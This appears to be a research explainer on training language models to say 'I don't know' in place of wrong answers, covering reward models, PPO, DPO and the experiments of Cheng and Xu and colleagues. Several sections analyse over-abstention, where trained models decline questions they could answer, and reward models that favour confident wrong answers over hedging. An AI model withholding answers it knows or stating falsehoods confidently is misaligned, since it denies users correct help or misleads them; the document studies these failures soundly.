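# Training language models to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer

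## What is ranked, and how does a model learn from it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. When asked for a fact it didn't learn in training, it can still produce a fluent answer, often a false one. Researchers call this hallucination. Some methods for reducing it train the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and a correct answer to either, without adding new facts.

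A response to a question with a checkable answer can be correct, wrong or an abstention, which means that it declines to answer for lack of knowledge. The three-level order ranks correct answers first, abstentions second and wrong answers last. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, illustrates this order with two examples. In both, the user asks for an MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can recall it and should simply give it. The hash of "gremlin" does not, so a good response says that the model is unsure and recommends a tool that can calculate it. Inventing a hash violates the spec, and the violation is worse if the model doesn't hedge.

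Abstaining for lack of knowledge differs from refusing for safety reasons, although some papers call both "refusal" or "rejection". A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well be able to do so, but its developers trained it not to because the answer could cause harm. Both kinds of response can open with the same apology, so a program that identifies refusals by their wording can easily count them together.

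### Coverage, risk and accuracy

Measuring what this training does to a model requires three numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, or one minus precision. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, with abstentions counted as not correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Training then turns 25 of its 40 wrong answers into abstentions and changes nothing else. In the last row of the table, training also turns 10 correct answers into abstentions as a side effect.

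| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 25 wrong answers become abstentions | 60 | 25 | 15 | 75% | 20% | 60% |
| 10 correct answers become abstentions as well | 50 | 35 | 15 | 65% | 23% | 50% |

In the second row, risk halves while accuracy stays the same. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show no improvement, and a rival model that guessed on those 25 questions and got two right would rank higher. According to *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025), models hallucinate partly because developers optimise them for tests whose right-or-wrong scoring rewards any answer over abstention.

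The last row shows over-abstention, the loss of answers that would have been correct. Accuracy falls by ten points, and risk rises slightly because there are still 15 errors but fewer answers. Risk needs to be reported with coverage, because a model can get a risk of zero by answering one easy question correctly and abstaining on the other 99.

### From pairs to a trained model

Developers teach the model this order with preference pairs. Each pair consists of a question and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. The three-level order allows three kinds of pair: a correct answer over an abstention, an abstention over a wrong answer, and a correct answer over a wrong one.

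To learn from pairs, a training method needs some link between "this response won" and a number that it can optimise. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response $y$ to a question $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

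If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, a correct answer is preferred to an abstention 73% of the time, an abstention is preferred to a wrong answer equally often, and a correct answer is preferred to a wrong one 88% of the time. Any three descending rewards would give the same order. The size of the gaps between them is a separate choice, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

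A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Developers fit it by minimising the pairwise loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset of pairs $\mathcal{D}$. The loss shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one.

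The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a question, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The language model's weights don't change. If the highest-scoring response is an abstention, the user sees an abstention.

The other common use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the better-scoring ones more probable, clipping each update so that no single step moves the model far. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that PPO also needs a critic, a further model that estimates what score to expect, and that this adds to the cost in computation and memory. The objective is

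$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to question $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

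Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to that objective. The best possible policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

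$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for the reward $r$. The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the question, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same question, so it cancels. What remains, for the model in training, is the implied reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive for a response that training has made more probable than it was in the reference model and negative for one that training has made less probable. The DPO loss for a single pair is the reward model's pairwise loss with the implied reward put in place of the score:

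$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Developers minimise the average of this quantity over all pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. The symbols keep their earlier meanings, and the logarithms are natural.

Suppose "I don't know" is the chosen response in a pair, a particular wrong answer is the rejected one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the probability of "I don't know" from 2% to 10% and lowers that of the wrong answer from 30% to 15%, the implied rewards become 0.16 and −0.07, and the loss drops to 0.58. Each pair influences training most when the implied rewards put its two responses in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because in their experiments a version without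 it could make the model's output degenerate.

The same algebra shows how much $\beta$ matters for abstention. Suppose the reference model abstains on a question 10% of the time and is wrong the other 90%, and abstaining earns one more unit of reward than a wrong answer. The optimal policy then abstains 23% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training only approximates the optimum, but two teams that use identical pairs and different settings of $\beta$ can end up with very different models.

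Each pair compares responses to the same question, so it gives no information about how an abstention compares with responses to a different question. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability falls faster.

In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or outperformed it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Those tasks did not include deciding when to abstain, so the results are a reason to trust the optimiser but little evidence of how well it teaches a model to say "I don't know".

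### Where the order comes from

The argument for using feedback, and not just more examples to imitate, goes back at least to a 2023 talk by John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led a team working on ChatGPT and RLHF, according to UC Berkeley's notice. Schulman argued that supervised learning is not enough to avoid hallucination and that RLHF can help a model be truthful and express uncertainty, according to the summary in Upcarta's *Reinforcement learning from human feedback progress and challenges*.

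Imitation might fall short because the person who writes an example answer does not know which facts the model has learned. Imitating a correct answer that the model could not have produced teaches it to state things it has no basis for, and imitating "I don't know" on a question it could have answered teaches it to hold back. Feedback on the model's own responses avoids both problems, at least in principle, because it depends on what the model got right. Such feedback does not by itself settle where an abstention should rank.

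The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks five outcomes under the heading "Express uncertainty". From best to worst, they are: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Without the two hedged outcomes, this is the three-level order of right answer, no answer, and wrong answer. Under the Spec, a model should hedge with phrases such as "I think" if it has a leading guess, and abstain with phrases such as "I don't know" or "I was unable to solve" if it doesn't.

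The examples don't quite match the ranking. On a hard competition math problem, OpenAI gives the same verdict, "minor issues", to an admission of failure after several attempts and to a flawed solution that flags a doubtful assumption, although the ranking puts abstaining above a hedged wrong answer. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is replying only that the question is too hard. Abstention therefore gets its middle place only if the model has tried to solve the problem.

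OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the document on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. The August update gave clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The five-outcome ranking is therefore best cited as the October 2025 wording, not as current policy.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trains on this particular ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes training toward the Spec as a whole and evaluating against it. It does not reveal whether any reward places "no answer" between a right answer and a wrong one, or how far from each.

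OpenAI's compliance scores do not settle the question either. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested the company's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. There are fewer than three prompts per clause on average, and the overall score combines every topic from tone to safety, so it could rise with no change in abstention.

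### Why ordinary preference data may not contain the order

Relying only on the preference data that laboratories already collect has two problems, even though people presumably dislike false answers. The first is that the data may contain few abstentions. In the standard procedure, a model writes two responses and a person picks one. If the model rarely abstains, few pairs contain an abstention, and a reward model trained on those pairs has to extrapolate when it scores one.

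The second is bias. A rater who cannot check a fact has to judge the answer by how it reads. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, pointed out that the procedure puts one stand-in after another in place of its real goal, and that every stand-in can add error. The rater's judgement approximates the truth, which is the aim, and the reward model approximates the rater's judgement. A bias toward confident answers can enter at either step.

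*Relying on the Unreliable* (January 2024) reports evidence that raters disliked hedging, from an analysis of four public preference datasets, including Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data and OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters did not favour emphatic certainty either, since phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The effect is small, and it comes from counts across texts that differ in many other ways.

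The reward model trained on those datasets showed a much larger effect. In the same study, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The researchers scored opening phrases such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so the scores depended only on the wording. Readers also take plain statements as confident. In a trivia game, participants relied on an unhedged opening nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an emphatic one. So an ordinary, unhedged wrong answer from a chatbot belongs at the bottom of OpenAI's ranking.

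Later work found the same tendency in other reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (October 2024) added explicit confidence scores to the responses in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The reward models systematically favoured responses with high stated confidence.

The problem persisted in March 2026. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench2 leaderboard, on questions from four benchmarks. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when the same kind of wrong answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge was on the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding and removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations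 that corresponds to hedging. After that, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they could already distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and hedged answers where they could not. So the reward models did contain some information about their own reliability, which the bias toward direct answers had hidden.

All of these experiments concern hedged answers. Fein and colleagues test against an ideal order, from best to worst, of direct right, hedged right, hedged wrong and direct wrong, which is OpenAI's ranking without "no answer" in the middle. A reward model that marks down "I'm not entirely sure, but" probably wouldn't score "I don't know" highly either, but that is an inference from a related case. In more direct tests, reward models trained only on helpfulness seldom favour abstention.

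Some rated data contains part of the order because its designers asked for it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for rating honesty from 1 to 5. A confident and entirely wrong answer gets 1, an unconfident and entirely wrong one gets 2, and "I don't know" gets 3. Pairs drawn from these scores would rank abstention above an entirely wrong answer, but not above a confident answer with minor errors, which also gets 3. A rating prompt also cannot supply abstentions that the model never wrote, so somebody has to add them to the data and decide which questions should have them.

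## How are preference pairs built from a model's own answers?

The questions a model should abstain on depend on the model. To identify them, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked a model each question ten times and used its success rate as a measure of whether it knew the answer. They then built preference pairs from its responses. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. A search of its responses for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" showed that it almost never abstained before training. The model is small and dated now, but researchers still build on the procedure.

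### Deciding what the model knows

The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short reference answers. About 79,000 were used for training, 8,763 for validation and a separate 11,313 for testing. Cheng and colleagues drew ten responses to each question at a temperature of 1.0, excluding the least likely tokens. At this temperature, the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the ten responses can differ. A program marked a response correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. A question's sampled accuracy is the share of its ten responses that were marked correct.

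A question counts as known if its sampled accuracy is at or above the known-question threshold, and as unknown if it is below. With ten samples per question, the threshold can be set from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Cheng and colleagues used 1.0 in their main runs, so a single failure in ten tries made a question unknown. By this rule, 45.05% of the test questions counted as known for Llama-2-7b-chat.

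A rule this strict labels a wide range of questions "unknown". If the model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, it will get all ten right only 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, the question gets the same label as one the model has never got right. Lower thresholds are noisy too. At 0.5, a question with a true success rate of 40% still passes 37% of the time. Drawing more samples would reduce the noise at 0.5, but at 1.0 it would only make the rule stricter, since each extra sample is another chance to fail.

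Every question then gets a target response. For a known question, the target is one of the model's own correct responses, so training uses only facts the model could already produce. For an unknown question, the target is a fixed sentence containing the phrases "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and "I am not sure what the answer is". Supervised tuning, which trains a model to reproduce target responses, needs only these questions and their targets.

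### Turning labels into pairs

For preference training, Cheng and colleagues split the labelled questions in half. They used the first half for a supervised warm-up, which taught the model the abstention sentence. They then sampled several responses from the warmed-up model to each question in the second half, and made pairs by two rules:

- On a known question, a correct response is chosen and the abstention is rejected.
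- On an unknown question, the abstention is chosen and a wrong response is rejected.

The labels therefore describe the original model, while the answers in the pairs come from the warmed-up one. The abstention is a fixed sentence that a program can insert into any pair, but the other response has to come from the warmed-up model's samples. If that model always abstains on an unknown question, there is no wrong answer to reject, so the question can't produce a pair.

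The examples below apply the rules to three questions. The sampling results are invented, and we assume that the warmed-up model still gives the answers shown.

| Question | Correct samples | Pair at a threshold of 1.0 | Pair at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | 10 of 10 | "Mercury" over abstention | "Mercury" over abstention |
| In what year did the Suez Canal open? | 6 of 10 | Abstention over "1859" | "1869" over abstention |
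| Who won the 1923 Tour de France? | 0 of 10 | Abstention over "Ottavio Bottecchia" | Abstention over "Ottavio Bottecchia" |

Changing the threshold affects only the Suez question. At 1.0, the abstention is preferred to the wrong answer "1859" and the correct answer "1869" is unused, so training pushes the model to abstain on a question it usually gets right. At 0.5, "1869" is preferred to the abstention and "1859" is unused. The threshold therefore roughly sets how confident the model should be before the pairs favour answering.

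Neither rule pairs a correct answer directly with a wrong one. Each question covers only half of the three-level order, either a correct answer over "I don't know" or "I don't know" over a wrong answer. The model has to learn the full order by generalising across questions.

Cheng and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO, using the warmed-up model as the reference model and a $\beta$ of 0.1. DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to produce the abstention sentence properly, so they added a supervised term:

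$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t}\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{w,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the chosen response, $y_{w,<t}$ the tokens before it, and $N$ the response's length in tokens. Unlike the DPO loss, the supervised term falls only when the chosen response itself becomes more probable. Its weight $\alpha$ was 0.01 in the main run.

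The team's code repository, OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, includes the preference data for the 1.0 threshold and labelled datasets for four models. Its commands for supervised tuning use a learning rate of 0.00002, but the paper gives 0.0001.

### Did the pairs help?

The main measure, which Cheng and colleagues call the truthful rate, was the share of all questions on which the model either answers correctly or abstains when it doesn't know the answer. The rest are wrong answers and abstentions on questions whose answers it does know.

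They compared six methods. The simplest was a prompt telling the untrained model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The second was supervised tuning on the full set of labelled questions. DPO, best-of-10 selection and PPO started from the model warmed up on half the data and used the same preference pairs, which best-of-10 and PPO used to train a reward model.

The sixth method, threshold-conditioned tuning, is supervised tuning that covers every threshold at once. Cheng and colleagues, who call it hindsight instruction relabeling, merged the ten datasets made with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and added one in which every target was an abstention. They put a sentence before each question that gave a "knowledge expression confidence level", equal to 1.1 minus the threshold, so a level of 0.1 corresponds to the caution of the 1.0 threshold. Users can make the trained model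 more or less cautious by changing this number, without retraining it.

The tests covered TriviaQA and two datasets that were not used in training. Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries. ALCUNA contains questions about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of existing ones, so abstaining is always right. After the six methods, the last row of the table gives the score a model would get by abstaining on every question, calculated from the labels.

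| Method | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: abstained on unknown | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: abstained on unknown | Natural Questions: truthful | ALCUNA: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 19.75% | 41.72% | 61.47% | 91.67% |
| Supervised tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% | 98.01% |
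| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% | 98.08% |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% | 98.32% |
| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% | 92.66% |
| Threshold-conditioned tuning | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 15.40% | 56.90% | 72.30% | 98.96% |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 54.95% | 54.95% | 0% | 75.35% | 75.35% | 100% |

On TriviaQA, supervised tuning raised the truthful rate by almost 8 points over prompting but lost nearly 9 points of correct answers. DPO recovered those answers, gaining 10.73 points of correct answers over supervised tuning, but lost 7.60 points of abstentions on unknown questions. Best-of-10 raised the truthful rate slightly further than DPO did, but it required generating ten responses per question.

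DPO probably still lowered the model's accuracy somewhat. Before training, Llama-2-7b-chat got 45.05% of the test questions right in all ten samples, so its accuracy when it answered every question was almost certainly at least that high. None of the methods reached 40% accuracy.

On Natural Questions the order reversed, with supervised tuning at 69.92% truthful and DPO at 66.51%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training making the model more likely to answer, which does more harm when the model doesn't know the answers to three quarters of the questions. The tradeoff was worse on this dataset, where DPO gained 4.98 points in correct answers over supervised tuning but lost 8.39 points in abstentions on unknown questions.

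With 11,313 test questions, a three-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. It might be due to variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from a single figure for each method.

The results on ALCUNA are less informative than they look because its questions are about invented entities, which seem fairly easy to recognise as unfamiliar. Prompting alone produced abstentions on 91.67% of them. ALCUNA doesn't test the harder task of telling a half-remembered fact about a familiar subject from a well-remembered one.

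DPO's lead on TriviaQA also depends on the supervised term. Without it, the truthful rate at the 1.0 threshold was 66.14%, slightly below prompting. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 the rate was 77.89%, and with larger values, up to 1.0, it stayed between 75.55% and 76.68%. At a threshold of 0.5, where the model readily produced the abstention sentence, adding the term lowered the rate slightly, from 74.28% to about 72%. The 77.89% matches the main test result exactly, so Cheng and colleagues may have picked $\alpha$ by looking at the test set. That would inflate DPO's result slightly, although every non-zero value they tried at the 1.0 threshold beat supervised tuning.

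### Wrong answers, coverage and risk

The truthful rate treats a wrong answer and an abstention on a question the model can answer as equally bad, although the pairs are meant to teach the model that a wrong answer is worse. Separating the two requires the rate of wrong answers, which Cheng and colleagues report for the models in their ablations (experiments that change one part of the set-up at a time). For best-of-10, the rate appears in a sample output in OpenMOSS's repository. The file name suggests supervised tuning, but the figures match the best-of-10 result to two decimal places.

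The table adds coverage and risk, calculated from these rates. "Known" and "unknown" refer to the labels at a threshold of 1.0.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained on unknown | Abstained on known | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 6.00% | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| 7B, best-of-10 | 38.37% | 40.59% | 11.53% | 9.51% | 47.9% | 19.9% |
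| 13B, supervised | 33.92% | 41.43% | 17.45% | 7.20% | 41.1% | 17.5% |
| 70B, supervised | 57.78% | 22.68% | 10.78% | 8.66% | 66.4% | 13.0% |
| 7B, supervised on Mistral's labels | 18.35% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 3.31% | 21.7% | 15.3% |
| 7B, supervised on Baichuan's labels | 8.85% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 1.71% | 10.6% | 16.2% |

The supervised 7B model answered only about a third of the questions and got about one in six of those wrong. It abstained on 43% of the questions labelled known, which the original model had got right ten times out of ten. Best-of-10 abstained on 26% of the known questions.

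Best-of-10 answered 13.3 percentage points more of the test set than supervised tuning did, and about a quarter of the additional answers were wrong. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Best-of-10 has the higher truthful rate, but a hospital or a law firm might reasonably prefer the supervised model.

DPO probably made a similar trade-off. Questions labelled unknown made up 54.95% of all questions. The DPO model abstained on 38.59% of all questions within that group and attempted the remaining 16.36%, while the supervised model attempted 8.76%. Some of those attempts will have been correct, but a model that attempts nearly twice as many unknown questions is likely to make more errors, even if its truthful rate is higher.

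### How the truthful rate depends on the labels

A correct answer counts towards the truthful rate regardless of the question's label, but an abstention counts only if the label is "unknown". At a threshold of 1.0, that label includes questions that the original model got right nine times out of ten. Abstaining on one of these questions earns full credit, even though the user would otherwise very probably have received a correct answer.

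The testing procedure widens this gap. Cheng and colleagues made the labels from random samples, but tested every method except best-of-10 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. If a model gives the right answer in six samples out of ten, its most probable answer is usually the right one. So the original model would probably have answered many "unknown" questions correctly with greedy decoding. Abstaining on those questions is over-abstention in the ordinary sense, but the metric counts it as a success.

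The supervised model's results give some evidence of this. The known questions it attempted account for 25.81 points, but its correct answers total 28.57 points, so at least 2.76 points of correct answers must have come from questions labelled unknown. That is nearly a third of the unknown questions it attempted.

The last row of the results table shows how much the labels can distort a comparison. On Natural Questions, a model that never answers has a truthful rate of 75.35%, higher than any of the six methods. The ranking on that dataset is therefore weak evidence of which method best separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. The problem is milder on TriviaQA, where always abstaining scores 54.95% and all six methods score well above that. Coverage and risk avoid the problem because they don't depend on the labels.

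### Thresholds, model size and borrowed labels

The ablations in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* vary the threshold, the model size and the source of the labels. All three used supervised tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about training on preference pairs.

Raising the threshold labels more questions as unknown. Models trained with a higher threshold answered fewer questions correctly, abstained on more of the unknown ones, and had a higher truthful rate. Cheng and colleagues concluded that a high threshold helps a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, while a low one makes it more helpful. Part of the rise in truthful rate could come from how it is measured. If the test questions are relabeled at each threshold, more abstentions count as successes at higher thresholds. If the test labels always use a threshold of 1.0, a model trained at 1.0 has an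 advantage because its training labels used the same threshold.

Threshold-conditioned tuning had a higher truthful rate than separate supervised runs across the thresholds, with similar rates of correct answers and of abstentions on unknown questions. A developer who is unsure which threshold to use can therefore postpone the choice without losing much performance, at least on these questions.

The truthful rate rose with model size, from 74.75% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 75.35% for the 13-billion one and 80.55% for the 70-billion one. These rates are not strictly comparable, because each model's labels came from its own answers, but the 70-billion model also answered almost twice as many questions as the smallest and had a lower risk (13.0% against 17.4%). It can recall more facts, though, which would lower its risk even if it were no better at recognising which questions it can't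 answer correctly.

For the smaller models, Cheng and colleagues kept the version that did best on the validation set. They used the final version of the largest model because the version with the lowest validation loss wrongly abstained on many known questions.

The procedure is based on the idea that the labels should come from the model being trained. To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the answers of two other models of about the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. The truthful rate dropped from 74.75% to 69.00% with Mistral's labels and to 61.92% with Baichuan's. With Baichuan's labels, Llama abstained on about four fifths of the questions it had originally got right every time.

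Both borrowed sets also contained many abstentions. Cheng and colleagues found that models abstain more when their training data contains more abstentions, so some of the damage may come from the number of "unknown" labels rather than their placement. Risk, the share of answers that are wrong, helps separate these explanations. A model that answers only the tenth of questions it is most confident about should have a much lower risk than one that answers a third. With Baichuan's labels, coverage fell from 34.6% to 10.6%, but risk fell only from 17.4% to 16.2%. The model answered far fewer questions without getting much better at choosing which ones to answer. This supports using a model's own labels, although a fairer test would compare own and borrowed labels with the same share of abstentions.

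### Grading mistakes and borderline questions

String matching decides whether a sample is correct, and it takes little enough compute to grade hundreds of thousands of responses. Earlier research cited by Cheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on a subset of TriviaQA and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions. It can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference answer is "Holland", it rejects "the Netherlands" unless the dataset lists that as an alternative. If the reference answer is "1869", it accepts "it opened in 1859, not 1869" because the response contains the right year.

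A strict threshold magnifies the first kind of mistake. At a threshold of 1.0, if the program marks even one correct sample as wrong, a known question is labeled unknown, and the pair then teaches the model to abstain on it. These errors are probably most common on questions whose answers have several names or spellings, so the model could learn to abstain on those questions even when it knows the answer.

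The fixed abstention sentence makes abstentions easy to count, but only if the model keeps to the wording. On ALCUNA, the DPO model sometimes rephrased the sentence, so Cheng and colleagues had to search for a shorter piece of it. Any abstention that such a search misses counts as a wrong answer. This may partly explain why DPO did poorly without the supervised term, since that model had trouble producing the sentence. The fixed sentence also leaves no room for partial knowledge. If a model can reliably give the decade but not the year, it has to either guess the year or abstain from the whole question.

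Borderline questions like the Suez one are a problem even with perfect grading, because two questions about which the model is almost equally unsure can get opposite labels. One remedy is to discard them by keeping only the questions that the model gets right in all ten samples or in none. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, instead trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer would be correct. They measured confidence by a question's distance from the probe's dividing line between likely right and likely wrong. Among the questions nearest the line, the probe did little better than chance. An and colleagues kept the quarter of questions farthest from it and used them for supervised tuning, not DPO. Their score combines how well a model answers known questions with how well it abstains on unknown ones.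 With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the score on TriviaQA was 75.0 with no filter, 76.2 with the ten-sample filter and 77.6 with the probe. Training on the quarter nearest the line gave 73.2. The ten-sample filter achieved almost half of the probe's gain without access to the model's internals. Discarding too many questions lowered the score, to 68.1 when only the farthest 6.25% were kept. An and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on short answers, so it remains open whether the filter helps larger models or longer responses.

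## Can a reward model learn the three-level order?

If a reward model scores a fluent wrong answer above "I don't know", best-of-n selection returns the wrong answer and PPO makes such answers more common. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the three-level order, tested its rankings, and then used it to train Llama 2 Chat 7B, the same small model that Cheng and colleagues used. They call the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF) because an automatic check of what the model knows replaces human ratings.

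### One pair per question

Xu and colleagues sample several responses to each question and grade them. The number of correct samples decides which pair the question produces:

- If all samples are correct, a correct answer beats an abstention.
- If only some are correct, a correct answer beats a wrong one.
- If none are correct, an abstention beats a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues pick each response in a pair at random from the samples of its kind. If the model produced no abstentions, they insert one of 50 that ChatGPT wrote. The examples they print all mention limited computing ability and recommend a calculator.

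For the half-known Suez question, this rule produces the pair "1869" over "1859", whereas Cheng and colleagues' strictest threshold produced "I don't know" over "1859". Under this rule, no half-known question produces a pair containing an abstention, so the reward model has to learn where "I don't know" ranks on such questions from the questions the language model always or never gets right.

### Agreement in place of reference answers

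Many questions have no reference answer to grade against. For these, Xu and colleagues use self-consistency, the tendency of a model to repeat an answer it knows and to vary one it is making up. If $N$ is the number of samples and $N_s$ is how many of them give the most common answer, the rule is

$$\text{chosen response} = \begin{cases} \text{an answer} & \text{if } N_s > t \\ \text{an abstention} & \text{if } N_s < t \end{cases} \qquad t = \lceil N/2 \rceil$$

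With ten samples, six matching answers favour answering, four favour abstaining, and exactly five produce no pair.

Agreement is an imperfect substitute for correctness, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The pair then trains the reward model to prefer that mistake to an abstention. The rule also picks the answer at random from all the answered samples, not only the matching ones. If six of ten answers agree, there is a 40% chance that it picks one of the four that don't match and ranks it above abstaining.

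Xu and colleagues applied this rule to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, using 2,000 training questions without their reference answers. They call GSM8K "out-of-domain", but the reward model and the language model both trained on GSM8K questions.

### Two stages of reward training, then PPO

The questions with reference answers were 14,000 generated arithmetic problems, such as 3075 × 8611, in hundreds of phrasings. Xu and colleagues used 10,000 to train the reward model, 3,000 as prompts for PPO and 1,000 for testing.

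Xu and colleagues trained the reward model, which started as a copy of Llama 2 Chat 7B, first on public preference data about helpfulness, so that it could still judge ordinary responses, and then for two passes on the new abstention pairs. After both stages, it picked the response that people preferred in 66.5% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 71.0% of OpenAI's summarisation pairs. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored 71.0% and 74.0%. Xu and colleagues give no scores from before the second stage, so it's unclear whether training on the abstention pairs made the model less accurate on these datasets.

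In the PPO stage, Llama 2 answered the 3,000 arithmetic prompts and 1,000 from GSM8K, and the reward model scored its responses.

### How well does it rank the pairs?

To test the reward model by itself, Xu and colleagues built pairs from the two test sets using the same rules, with true labels for GSM8K as well. In the table, "known" pairs contain a correct answer and an abstention, "unknown" pairs contain an abstention and a wrong answer, and "mixed" pairs contain a correct answer and a wrong one. Each figure is the share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

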